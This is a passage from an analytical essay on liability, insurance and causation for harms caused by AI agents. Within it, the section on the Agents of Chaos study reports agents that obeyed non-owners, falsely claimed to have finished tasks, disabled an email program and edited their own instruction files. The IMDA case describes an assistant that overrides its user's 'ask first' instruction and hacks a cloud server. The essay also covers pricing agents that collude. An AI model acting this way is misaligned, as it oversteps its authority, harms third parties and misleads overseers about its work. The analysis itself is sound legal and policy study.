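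The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worries about insurability will turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to grow as it did for cyber risk. Their view seems plausible for a bookkeeper's $396,000 loss, but less plausible for a developer whose model runs inside thousands of companies.

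### One model, thousands of claims

Suppose 1,000 firms run payment agents with the safeguards. Each agent has a 0.5% chance of doing $1,000,000 of harm this year. An insurer that covers them all expects five claims, totaling $5 million. If the accidents are independent, claims will exceed $12 million in only about one year in 500. The insurer can collect $5 million in premiums, hold another $7 million in reserve and almost always pay every claim.

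Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and the harm comes from a flaw that affects them all at once. The expected payout is still $5 million a year, but the insurer owes nothing in 199 years out of 200 and $1 billion in the other. It needs a reserve of $995 million. If investors want 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the reserve adds almost $50,000 to each firm's premium, compared with $350 when the accidents were independent. Few firms would pay that to insure against an expected loss of $5,000.

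More customers would normally help an insurer, because some have losses in years when others don't. Here, another 1,000 firms would bring in $5 million in premiums to cover expected losses, but would add $1 billion to the insurer's losses in the bad year.

Real agents fall between these two cases. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments. But each provider has several models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a backup model from another provider. Developers also fix flaws quickly. So far, attacks that would work on nearly all agents exist only as demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss.

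Insurers are worried anyway. According to *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

For now, insurers mostly set low coverage limits and exclude large failures at model providers. This exclusion protects the insurer but leaves deployers uncovered for losses they can do little to prevent. It also gives the insurer less reason to investigate the model itself. If developers were insured, the company that can fix the flaw would pay the premium, though the insurer would still need enough capital to cover a year of heavy losses.

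### Making insurance compulsory

The firm with $400,000 expects to lose only $8,000 a year if it has neither insurance nor safeguards. Full cover with the safeguards would cost it $15,000, so it won't insure voluntarily.

If the law requires full insurance cover, the firm can pay a $20,000 premium without safeguards, or a total of $15,000 for the safeguards and a lower premium, so it buys the safeguards. If the insurer can't verify them, the firm pays the $20,000 premium and is no more careful than before, but its victims still get paid.

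Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as they do with nuclear power companies.

Trout favours requiring leading developers to insure against catastrophic risks but not routine ones, because customers already punish companies for routine product failures, whereas young companies tend to neglect rare disasters. This reasoning is less convincing for a small deployer whose agent harms people who aren't its customers. Compulsory insurance like that for cars would suit such a deployer, provided insurers sell enough cover for its worst plausible loss.

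Requiring companies to insure against catastrophic risks would amount to a ban if nobody sold the insurance. Trout suggests that AI companies insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't form one, the government could require insurers to offer cover through a shared pool. The companies could not use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives, but a captive draws on its parent's money and is hardly an independent check on safety.

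Trout cites nuclear power as evidence that insurers could price such a policy, which some doubt. In the 1970s, insurers put the frequency of serious reactor accidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, while the American government's latest estimate was one in 20,000. The insurers' estimate turned out to be much closer to the actual rate. This is encouraging, but AI may be harder to price because a model changes far more between releases than a reactor does between inspections.

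### A government backstop

Private insurers wouldn't cover commercial nuclear power at a price utilities could afford, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Under the present system, each operator carries private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a second layer. The federal government backs both layers.

CSIS recommends preparing a similar scheme for AI. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues that combines about $500 million of private cover with an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. If the pool held $20 billion and an AI disaster cost $30 billion, private insurance would pay the first $500 million, the pool would pay the next $20 billion, and taxpayers would pay the remaining $9.5 billion.

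The obvious objection is moral hazard, since a developer that expects taxpayers to cover the worst losses has less reason to prevent them. Trout and colleagues make this objection to the American backstop for terrorism insurance, set up in 2002, which they say works as a subsidy.

One reply is that the industry's money is spent first. If five developers shared the $20 billion pool equally, each would owe $4 billion after any one of them caused a disaster, so they would have a strong reason to watch one another. Nuclear operators set up peer inspections after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and serious incidents then declined sharply. But the cost of a nuclear accident is spread across about a hundred reactors, and a $4 billion share could bankrupt a smaller AI developer.

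A second reply is that damages don't deter a developer beyond the point of bankruptcy, so taxpayer-funded cover above that point removes little deterrence. The government might also step in after a disaster even without having promised to. The bankruptcy argument works for a developer worth $5 billion, but not for one worth hundreds of billions, which could pay the last $9.5 billion itself. For a developer that large, the government could pay victims promptly and then recover what it can from the developer.

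An AI backstop would also be harder to define than a nuclear one. A nuclear accident happens at a known reactor, but a flawed model could cause small losses at thousands of companies in different industries, and somebody would have to decide which losses belonged to the same disaster. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought until January 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of roughly $1.4 billion. CSIS would therefore have Congress specify the type of failure, the size of loss and the certifying official in advance. The think tank's report also recommends independent verification of AI systems, which its sponsor, Fathom, promotes.

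Investors could take on some of the risk that would otherwise fall on taxpayers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but make them bear losses if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would need a clear definition of that disaster.

### Money tied to the agent

Another approach is to attach a fund to the agent itself. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) summarises a Roman precedent for this. A slave had no legal personality but could do business with a fund called a peculium. A master who had ordered a transaction was liable for all of it, but the master's liability for other business connected with the fund was limited to the fund's value.

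If the rule were applied to AI, a deployer might give a purchasing agent a fund of $50,000. A supplier could check the balance before dealing with the agent and know that the money was there if the agent broke a contract. But the rule also limits what the deployer can lose. A deployer with $10 million could put $50,000 behind an agent capable of doing $1,000,000 of harm, and the deployer would then take less care than under ordinary liability. A supplier can refuse to deal with an agent that has too little money behind it, but someone whose records the agent deletes has no such choice. At least towards third parties, the fund should therefore add to the deployer's liability rather than replace it.

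The slave was also a person and had their own reasons to look after the fund. With an AI agent, the prospect of losing the money deters only the person or firm that provided it.

Posted collateral works more like a deposit. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes one agent hiring another for a computation. The first agent puts the payment into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases the money when it receives proof that the job is done. This works well when a program can check the result, but no program can reliably decide whether a blog post is defamatory or a deleted file was valuable. Somebody still has to judge those cases.

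Collateral is also expensive. To make the $10,000 safeguards worth buying, the payment firm would have to post about $667,000, the same as the deductible. If locking up that money costs 5% a year, the firm pays about $33,000 a year, more than three times the price of the safeguards. Insurance is much cheaper if the insurer can verify the safeguards, because many firms share one reserve. The registry that the lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed in the 1990s would similarly pool risk across certified agents.

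Xu recognises that agents start with no assets and suggests that they stake their reputation instead, so that a default damages a public score. That penalty does little to deter a deployer that can delete the agent and start a new one with a clean record. It would work better if the score followed the deployer, because a default by one agent would then lose the deployer business on all its agents.

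## Harm produced by chains of agents with different principals

Connecting a harm to a particular firm becomes much harder when the agents of several firms deal with one another.

Splitting a job among many agents doesn't spread the liability or make it harder to assign if they all belong to one firm, just as splitting it among employees wouldn't. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they all belonged to OpenAI, so California had an obvious defendant when it sued on 16 November 2026 over that incident and other alleged attacks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions the case.

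Agents that belong to different firms can together do harm that none would have done alone. Ordinary software has already produced cases like this. IMDA's paper discusses *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore had failed to update some security credentials, so its software no longer received outside market prices. Another firm's trading program then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin on the exchange at about 250 times the market rate.

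The exchange argued that the trades were a mistake. Most of the judges looked at what the other firm's programmer knew when writing the code, found no knowledge of any mistake, and let the trades stand. In the minority view, the court should ask whether any reasonable trader would have recognised the price as a gross error. Both programs followed fixed rules, so it was possible to trace the trouble to a missed update. An AI agent can make choices that its programmer never considered, which leaves a court with much less evidence.

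Engineers often build systems around one agent, the orchestrator, which assigns tasks to sub-agents (AI agents that another AI agent starts or instructs). Gabison and Xian point out that liability for the orchestrator alone gives nobody a reason to improve the sub-agents. This matters a good deal if the sub-agents come from firms that pay none of the damages, but hardly at all if one firm runs every agent, because the firm that pays can then repair any of them.

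### A lunch for forty people

Suppose an architect's office expects 40 visitors, one of whom has a severe nut allergy. An employee tells the office's agent to order a nut-free lunch. The office's agent sends the order to the agent of a catering platform, which acts as broker. The platform's agent offers the job to a kitchen, whose agent starts a sub-agent to check the recipes.

On this platform, "nut-free" means the ingredients include no nuts. The sub-agent finds none in the recipes and answers yes. The kitchen's agent confirms the order, the platform's agent passes the confirmation on, and the office tells the visitor that the lunch is nut-free. But the kitchen fries its vegetables in oil it has also used for almond pastries. Its website warns about traces of nuts, but no agent in the chain asked about traces. The visitor ends up in hospital, with $80,000 in medical bills and lost earnings.

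The visitor has no contract with any of these firms, so the claim has to be in tort. Four months later, the visitor's lawyer asks for the records. The office still has its agent's log, but the platform deletes messages after 30 days. The sub-agent ran for 40 seconds and left no record except its final "yes". The company that built the kitchen's agent refuses to reveal the sub-agent's instructions because they are a trade secret.

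Some members of IMDA's working group expected problems like these. They thought it might be impossible to find out what had gone wrong in an agentic system, even with access to the code, because the behaviour also depends on the training data. Others replied that courts have always had to deal with poor evidence. That reply is reasonable for a single agent whose deployer kept good logs, but the visitor needs good logs from every firm in the chain.

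The protocols agents use to communicate wouldn't fill the gap. Blycha and colleagues explain that these protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

Suppose every record survives. The office can show that it asked for the right thing. The platform can show that it published its definition of "nut-free", and the kitchen can show that its answer was correct under that definition. All three tested their agents. A careful person might have asked whether the order was for somebody with an allergy, but each firm can say that another firm should have asked. If the court agrees with all of them, it will find none of them negligent. Vicarious liability doesn't help either, because it requires a careless act by at least one agent.

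Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. Gabison and Xian think courts may do this when a system is too complex or opaque to explain. But courts usually draw this inference only if the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm, and here each firm controlled only its own part. The visitor would probably have to sue all the firms together and persuade the court to treat the chain as one thing.

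A different problem arises when two agents both make errors and correcting either one alone would not have prevented the harm. Suppose the office's agent leaves "nut-free" out of the order, and the dessert contains almonds. The kitchen's sub-agent, which lists the allergens in every dish so that the kitchen can compare them with the customer's request, misses the almonds. The kitchen would still have sent the dessert if the office's agent had asked for a nut-free lunch, because the list showed no nuts. Listing the almonds would not have stopped the kitchen either, because nobody had asked it to avoid nuts.

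The "but for" test of causation clears both firms, because either error was enough to make the visitor ill.

American courts have an exception for this. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed, both count as causes. A court could treat the two errors the same way, so this is probably the easiest of the visitor's problems to solve. The exception doesn't help in the original version of the story, where nobody made an error.

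Sometimes a victim knows that one of two parties caused the harm but not which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired toward a third man, and one of them hit him. The California Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot wasn't his. The same rule would help a visitor who could show that either the platform's agent or the kitchen's agent had dropped the words "nut-free", but not which. But both hunters had been careless, and later courts have seldom shifted the burden of proof this way.

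### How fault gets lost among sub-agents

A chain of agents can cause harm without anyone being at fault, even when a single user starts the chain. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot starts several sub-agents, the ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material.

Nobody can sue the bots themselves. The user gave a general and lawful instruction, which is far from an act of copying. The usual grounds for holding one person liable for another's infringement also fail, because the user didn't know about the infringement and had no real ability to supervise it. The developer of CreatorBot can argue that it is a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

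Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved and how they influenced one another. For each AI system, the court would examine the goal it pursued, what it could predict and what safety features it had. It would treat these as evidence of the intent, foresight and care of the people behind the system.

This seems useful for CreatorBot, whose developer decided how freely it could start sub-agents and what they could do. The graph for the lunch order would be harder to draw because it needs records from every firm, and it might show no bad decision by anyone.

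### Karnow's case against proximate cause

Curtis Karnow anticipated much of this in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996), which starts from the two questions that American courts ask about causation. The first is whether the defendant's act was a cause in fact, roughly the "but for" test. The second is whether it was the proximate cause, meaning one of the causes that the law should make somebody pay for.

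Karnow illustrates the difference with a factory that has safely tested billions of matches in a room full of inert gas. One day oxygen leaks in and the factory burns down. The match is a cause in fact, but most people would blame the leak. Courts decide which cause to blame partly by asking what a reasonable person should have foreseen, and partly by asking who should have the job of preventing such accidents.

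The article then describes Alef, an imaginary air traffic control system made up of many programs on aircraft, at airports and in satellites. Aircraft manufacturers wrote some of these programs, pilots and controllers wrote others, and Alef's own programs wrote the rest. The mix changes from moment to moment. Alef might mistake a plane's sudden descent to avoid a collision for a fuel problem. Or two programs might compete for memory, causing Alef to lose contact with a plane at a critical moment.

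Every program involved may be a cause in fact. Karnow argues that a court can't sensibly pick out the proximate cause, because nobody could have foreseen that particular combination of programs, which no longer exists by the time of the trial. He concludes that the court should treat Alef's bad judgement like a freak storm, which breaks the link between the humans and the harm. Strict limits on what Alef may decide would prevent some accidents, but Karnow thinks they would also destroy the flexibility that makes Alef useful.

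Karnow's argument overstates the problem of foreseeability. A collision is the kind of harm that anyone who builds an air traffic control system should expect, even if nobody can predict how it will happen. Karnow accepts that only the type of harm needs to be foreseeable, but gives this too little weight.

One of Karnow's real examples also works against the argument. In 1995 a component that controlled hard drives was found to corrupt data when used with IBM's new operating system. Karnow says that no reasonable person would have predicted this, so there was no basis for holding either manufacturer liable. But a footnote quotes a report that somebody had found the flaw in 1994 and fixed it with a software patch, which the new operating system then disabled. A court could have asked who disabled the patch and whether they should have known better. Other failures that look like nobody's fault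 may also have ordinary explanations that an investigation would reveal.

Karnow is more convincing about how hard it is to choose which of several firms to hold liable when each did something sensible, which is the problem the visitor has with the lunch.

### A registry that pays whatever the cause

Karnow's solution is the Turing Registry. A developer submits an agent to the registry, which estimates its risk from factors such as what it can decide alone, how likely it is to stray outside its field and how quickly it shuts itself down after entering another network. Premiums are higher for more intelligent agents and for those that could reach a power grid. The registry then puts an encrypted certificate in the agent, and airlines, hotels and other businesses admit only agents that have one.

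The registry pays for harm as long as a certified agent was a cause in fact, regardless of fault or proximate cause. The "but for" test cleared both firms over the almond dessert, but it wouldn't block a claim here if both agents were certified, because the same fund covers every certified agent. The visitor would only have to show that the agents together caused the illness, not which error came first or counted for more.

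A certificate is hard to attach to software that copies and rewrites itself. Karnow therefore proposes that agents put an encrypted tag on every message they send, and that computers reject messages without one. The tag would show the registry that a message came from a certified source, even if the program that sent it had changed or no longer existed.

The scheme has large gaps. Karnow doubts that it could cover people outside the network, such as residents who lose power because Alef has diverted electricity to itself. The visitor is outside the network too, so the registry would have to promise payment to strangers, which would raise premiums. The registry might also limit its payments to immediate damage or to a fixed amount per event. Disputes over what the registry covers would still go to court.

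Karnow also bases the premiums mostly on what an agent can do, so a developer that makes an agent safer without making it less capable might save very little.

### What happened when researchers tried to break six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave when several people and other agents can contact them. The study used six agents set up with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Four agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer and could use email and the chat service Discord.

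Every agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, and many tried to trick or overload them. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong.

Several of these failures would make it harder to trace responsibility. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and some were vulnerable to people who pretended to be the owner. A log might therefore record an instruction to an agent without showing that its principal sent it. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another, so a fault could originate with an agent that never touched the victim's data.

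The agents' own accounts were also unreliable. Some claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't, such as deleting confidential information that was still accessible. One agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email program to protect a secret. Agents could also edit the files that held their operating instructions, so a court reading those files after an accident might not see what the owner had written.

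The researchers were looking for single examples of failure, so the study can't show how common such failures are. The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to help fake the sender of an email, and in another case agents coordinated over a suspicious request. Humans started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the features that let them work unprompted. Newer agents that need less prompting would probably leave fewer human instructions to trace.

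Shapira and colleagues ran the whole laboratory themselves and published the full Discord logs, an advantage that few victims will have. They didn't test whether an outsider could work out who was responsible. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach spent six days inside OpenAI, but they had to deal with only one company. The visitor would need similar access to the office, the platform and the kitchen.

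### Why sharing the bill weakens care

If a court solves the problem of proof by dividing the loss equally among the firms in a chain, each firm may have too little reason to be careful, as with the developer and deployer of the payment agent.

Suppose two firms' agents work together and are expected to cause $50,000 of harm a year. Each firm can buy a safeguard for $12,000 that cuts the expected harm by $20,000, whatever the other firm does. Both safeguards are worth buying, but if the firms split the damages equally, each saves only $10,000 by spending $12,000. The table shows what one firm pays in total.

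| | The other firm buys its safeguard | The other firm doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| This firm buys its safeguard | $17,000 | $27,000 |
| This firm doesn't | $15,000 | $25,000 |

The firm pays less without the safeguard in both columns. The other firm faces the same choice, so neither buys one and each pays $25,000. If both had bought safeguards, each would have paid only $17,000. The problem gets worse with more firms in the chain. If four firms shared the loss, a firm that spent $12,000 on a safeguard would reduce its own share of the loss by only $5,000.

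*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analysed this problem for people who work together and share what they produce. A member who works harder does all of that extra work but gets only part of the extra output, so each member has a reason to rely on the others.

Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, give a short version of the mathematics. A firm takes the right amount of care only if it loses a dollar for every extra dollar of harm, so every firm in the chain must have a share of 1. But if the firms together pay exactly the amount of the harm, their shares must add up to 1, so with two or more firms they can't all be 1. Border warns that this argument covers only rules under which payments rise smoothly with the harm, and that ruling out the others takes a longer proof.

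Holmstrom's solution is to drop the requirement that the payments add up to the total. An outsider can fine the whole team when results are poor and keep the money. Applied to liability, this means each firm pays the full loss. Justia's *Injury and Accident Law* notes that strict liability could give several injurers the right incentives if each faced 100% of the damages instead of splitting them. A firm in the example would then buy the safeguard, because spending $12,000 would save it $20,000.

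The victim shouldn't receive the money twice, so the second payment would have to go to the government or a fund. Double payment can also stop useful work. Suppose the chain is worth $40,000 a year to the two firms together. The safeguards cost $24,000 and leave $10,000 of expected harm, so the chain is worth running. But if both firms pay for that remaining harm in full, their costs come to $44,000 and they stop running the chain.

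Teams whose members dislike risk are an exception. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one when results are poor, can make such a team work hard enough without an outsider keeping any money. However, a court seems unlikely to spare one careless firm while punishing the others.

Sharing liability can lead to too much care as well as too little. Guttel, a legal scholar, distinguishes precautions that replace one another from precautions that make one another more effective. If the platform and the kitchen can each catch the same mistake, their precautions are of the first kind, and each may leave the job to the other. Their precautions are of the second kind if a clear question from the platform is more useful when the kitchen checks the answer properly. Guttel finds that when precautions make one another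 more effective, liability can make firms spend too much on care, under either negligence or strict liability.

### When negligence restores the incentive

A negligence rule avoids the problem of shares because a careful firm pays no damages. Suppose a court expects both firms in the example to buy safeguards. If only one does, the other is liable for all of the remaining $30,000 of expected harm, so it would save money by spending $12,000 on its own safeguard. If neither does, each owes $25,000 in expected damages, which it could avoid by spending $12,000. Buying the safeguard is therefore cheaper whatever the other firm does.

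But the court has to notice when a safeguard is missing. If the other firm has bought its safeguard, a firm without one expects to pay $30,000 times the chance that the court finds out. If that chance is one in three, the firm expects to pay $10,000, which is less than the $12,000 the safeguard costs, so it has no financial reason to buy one. The chance has to be above 40% for the rule to work.

A court can read the kitchen's standing instructions and check whether they tell its agent to ask about allergies, but it would find it much harder to judge whether the platform had tested enough unusual orders. The activity-level problem also remains. Firms may run too many chains because victims bear the last $10,000 of expected harm.

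### Who should pay the visitor?

Lawmakers could choose among several rules for dividing a loss like the visitor's $80,000.

| Rule | Reason to take care | What the victim has to prove | Who may find it unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | Strong if courts can measure fault | Each firm's fault | A victim who can't collect a bankrupt firm's share |
| Joint and several liability | Depends on which firms can pay | That at least one firm with money is liable | A slightly careless firm that pays for the rest |
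| Market-share liability | Weak | That interchangeable products did the harm, and who sold how much | A firm whose product hurt nobody |
| Strict liability for whoever started the chain | Strong for the starter, weak for others unless contracts pass the cost on | Who started the chain, and that it caused the harm | A starter whose partners made the mistake |
| Pooled fund | Depends on how well premiums reflect care | That a covered agent was involved | Careful firms, if everybody pays the same premium |

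Proportionate liability is the hardest rule for courts to apply. Gabison and Xian say that courts dislike dividing damages by each party's contribution because those contributions are so hard to estimate, and that courts impose joint and several liability when they can't separate the causes.

If the kitchen and the platform are both at fault and the kitchen is bankrupt, joint and several liability makes the platform cover the kitchen's share. As *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* puts it, one wrongdoer serves as the insurer of another. This gives the platform a reason to check that the kitchens it works with can pay.

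*Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 2000) concludes that neither joint and several liability nor several-only liability is better in general, and that which one deters more depends on how much money the defendants have. Both rules also apply only when somebody is liable. If no firm was negligent and strict liability doesn't apply, neither rule makes anyone pay.

Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a California case about the drug DES. The victim couldn't tell which company had made the doses that harmed her, so the court made each manufacturer pay damages in proportion to its market share. A manufacturer could avoid liability by proving that its product hadn't caused her harm.

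Karnow notes that market-share liability works only for interchangeable goods, and that a court refused to extend it to asbestos. Most AI agents are too different from one another to qualify. It might work if three suppliers sold identical copies of one open-weight model and nobody could tell whose copy had made the mistake. Even then, a supplier with 30% of the market that prevented $20,000 of harm would save only $6,000, so the rule has the same weakness as an equal split.

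Strict liability for whoever started the chain is much easier to apply, because the visitor knows who ordered lunch. The office also knew about the allergy and could have telephoned the kitchen, so it may have been able to prevent the accident more easily than anyone else. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether the firm behind an orchestrator should be strictly liable for all the agents the orchestrator directs. They warn that this rule could discourage firms from using agents at all if they can't manage or insure the risk.

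The rule works less well when the fault lies further down the chain. An office that orders lunch twice a year can't do much about a kitchen's sub-agent. It could demand an indemnity from the platform, but it would probably have to accept the platform's standard terms. It may also be unclear who started a chain, for example if the kitchen's agent first sent the office an offer.

Mark Burgess argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that whoever receives an offer or an answer is free to refuse it, so the party that accepts it is responsible. On this view, an agent that follows bad advice from its language model is responsible for doing so, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. In the lunch chain, the office would again be responsible, because it accepted the platform's confirmation.

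This is a useful reminder that agents should check what other agents tell them, but as a liability rule it is too lenient toward liars. Burgess writes that if a tool lies about its results, the agent using the tool is responsible for rejecting them. A kitchen that knowingly gave false answers about nuts would then have a good excuse, though Burgess allows that proof of negligent policies could shift the blame. The theory also gives little help to someone like the visitor, who accepted lunch but never agreed to rely on four AI agents.

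Joint liability to the victim, with the final bill divided by fault, suits a developer and a deployer, and it would probably also work best for businesses whose agents act in a chain. But these businesses would have to compensate an injured stranger without proof of fault, so that the stranger could collect without reconstructing what the agents did.

To divide liability among the firms, lawmakers could borrow from *Summers v. Tice* and presume that a firm is at fault if it can't produce its agent's log. That would give firms a reason to keep records. Joint liability would be hard on small firms, since a kitchen with one bad order could owe the full $80,000 until it recovered money from the others. Compulsory insurance or a fund like Karnow's could cover the first payment.

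### Pricing agents that never agreed to anything

Two petrol stations on the same road could each let an AI agent set their prices and tell it to maximise profit. Each agent could learn that if it cuts its price, the other soon does the same and both earn less. The agents would then settle on high prices without exchanging a message, and motorists would overpay.

Suppose two competing firms use AI agents to set prices, and each agent watches the other and keeps its prices high. Prices would fall if either agent competed properly, so both agents pass the "but for" test of causation. Liability also requires a legal wrong, which is missing here. The Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits agreements, and firms that merely watch each other and keep their prices high generally don't break it.

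Economists have good evidence that software can learn to collude on prices. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published a study of simple learning programs that set prices in a simulated market. The programs were not told to collude and could not communicate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own for a while, and then both prices gradually rose again. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which made it doubtful that the same would happen in a real market.

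Language models reach high prices much more quickly. Gabison and Xian cite a 2024 experiment by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, in which agents built on GPT-4 did so within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the instructions affected prices considerably. For example, prices were lower when the agents were reminded that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. In places with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software, which fits the theory well. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how they set prices. The software was far simpler than today's agents, which can reason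 about how a rival will respond.

Courts have an easier task when competitors use the same supplier. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords, and alleged that competing landlords had shared private data through it. The common supplier gave the government a defendant and a possible agreement. The government would have neither if two stations bought their agents from different companies. Blycha and colleagues list price-fixing by different organisations' agents among the questions that courts answer slowly, if at all.

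Mukherjee and Chang include algorithmic price-fixing among the cases for their framework, which treats an agent's pursuit of a goal as a stand-in for intent. That may not be enough to show intent to fix prices, because each station's agent is pursuing its owner's profit, which is lawful, and would behave in much the same way whether or not it expected the other to cooperate.

If a court does find an agreement, each member of an American cartel can be liable for three times the harm that the whole cartel did, and can't recover a share from the others. This is close to Holmstrom's solution, because the firms' payments can add up to far more than the loss and no firm can count on the others to pay part of its bill. These penalties are a strong deterrent, but they don't apply to agents that collude without an agreement.

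Lawmakers could instead regulate what the deployer controls. Before a station lets an agent set prices, it can test the agent in a simulated market against copies of itself and other common agents. If prices stay well above the competitive level, the station can change the agent's instructions or choose a different agent. A station that skipped the test or ignored a bad result could be liable for the overcharge, even if it had made no agreement with anyone.

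Deciding what price is too high would be difficult. The law also lets a human manager avoid starting a price war, and station owners could fairly ask why their software has to be more competitive than they are. One answer is that agents can watch every rival and respond within seconds, so they may be able to keep prices high in markets where people would fail.

Without a rule like this, nobody in the chain has a reason to object to collusion. The office, the platform and the kitchen all wanted the visitor to have a safe lunch, and each would have wanted to know if another made a mistake. But the petrol stations both make more money when their agents collude, so neither has any interest in finding out whether they do.

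## Harm that no deployer could have foreseen

A firm that runs a single agent and keeps perfect records is easy to identify and sue. But if nobody in its position could have foreseen the harm, a victim who has to prove negligence will usually lose. The firm therefore also has no financial reason to prevent such harm.

### Where foreseeability enters a negligence claim

Foreseeability comes up at three stages. At the duty stage, the claimant has to show that carelessness by the defendant could foreseeably have hurt somebody in the claimant's position. That is usually easy, because the claimant needn't say how the harm would have happened.

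At the breach stage, a court decides which precautions were worth taking based on how likely and how serious the harm looked beforehand. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of the ground and hit a woman in the road. Balls had left the ground only about six times in 30 years. The House of Lords accepted that such an accident was foreseeable but held that the club hadn't been careless, because the chance of hitting anybody was so small.

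When a court decides whether a loss is too remote to be compensated, the kind of loss must have been foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy in Edinburgh won damages for burns from a paraffin lamp that workmen had left by a manhole, although nobody had expected the explosion that burned him. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, where sparks from welding ignited it and the fire burned a wharf. The ship's operators didn't have to pay for the fire because they could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but not that it would catch fire on water.

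The result depends a good deal on how broadly the court describes the harm. If the judges in *The Wagon Mound* had described the harm as "damage to a wharf by oil", the wharf's owner would have won.

The Singapore group had the same difficulty with a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. One view was that its deployer should foresee financial losses, if only from bad trades, so the theft is a foreseeable kind of harm that came about in an unexpected way. Nearly everything a trading agent could do wrong would count as financial loss, so on this view remoteness would hardly limit the deployer's liability.

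### The assistant that broke into a server

IMDA's paper applies these rules to an invented case. Company Y sells an AI agent as a personal assistant and warns that it may sometimes act unexpectedly. Alice gives the agent access to a document, stored with cloud provider Z, that contains her phone number and card details. She tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. She then asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight.

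At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance. The agent can't open the document, so it breaks into Z's servers. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers then fall victim to identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it recognised this as a high-impact step and would normally have asked Alice first, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

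Z and the other customers want compensation. The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the parties could foreseeably harm them. Singapore law also requires proximity, a close enough relationship between the two sides, which is harder to show. Y has never dealt with Z's other customers, and a duty to them would be close to a duty to everybody. One could reply that Y meant its agent for wide use and that customers already expect software firms to fix security flaws.

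The next question is whether anyone was careless.

| Party | What reasonable care might have required | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclosing remaining weaknesses | It can't anticipate every use of a general model |
| Tool provider | Perhaps blocking websites known to be harmful | The tool clicked where the agent told it to |
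| Company Y | Testing the agent for disobedience and illegal shortcuts; letting users approve actions | It warned users about unexpected actions |
| Alice | Telling the agent to ask first; perhaps watching it work | She did tell it, and she was asleep |
| Provider Z | Ordinary security; perhaps measures aimed at agents | It met the industry standard |

Members disagreed about how much to expect from the model developer. Some would have accepted general tests and guardrails, while others thought the developer's control over the model justified stricter demands. The group also questioned whether an ordinary user should have to watch a general-purpose agent constantly, since that would leave little reason to have one.

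According to its written reasoning, the agent considered Alice's instruction to ask first and overrode it, so a better instruction probably wouldn't have prevented the harm. That would clear Alice of causing the harm, but written reasoning doesn't always reflect why an agent acted.

At the remoteness stage, the defendants could argue that hacking is an abnormal escalation from booking a class. *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a Business Times column by the chief technology officer of GovTech Singapore, lends this argument some support, suggesting that even a generous view of what is predictable becomes shaky at that point. If every party took reasonable care, which the group thought possible, the victims get nothing however a court rules on remoteness.

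Under strict liability, Z and the others would only have to show that the agent caused their losses. One firm, chosen because it is wealthy or close to the victim, might pay at once and then recover shares from the other firms.

The group split over whether strict liability suits AI agents. Supporters expected it to encourage narrower products and better safeguards. Opponents replied that it had traditionally applied to hazardous activities and to products with a clear scope, whereas a general assistant could cause harm almost anywhere. They also worried that users who never had to pay damages would become careless.

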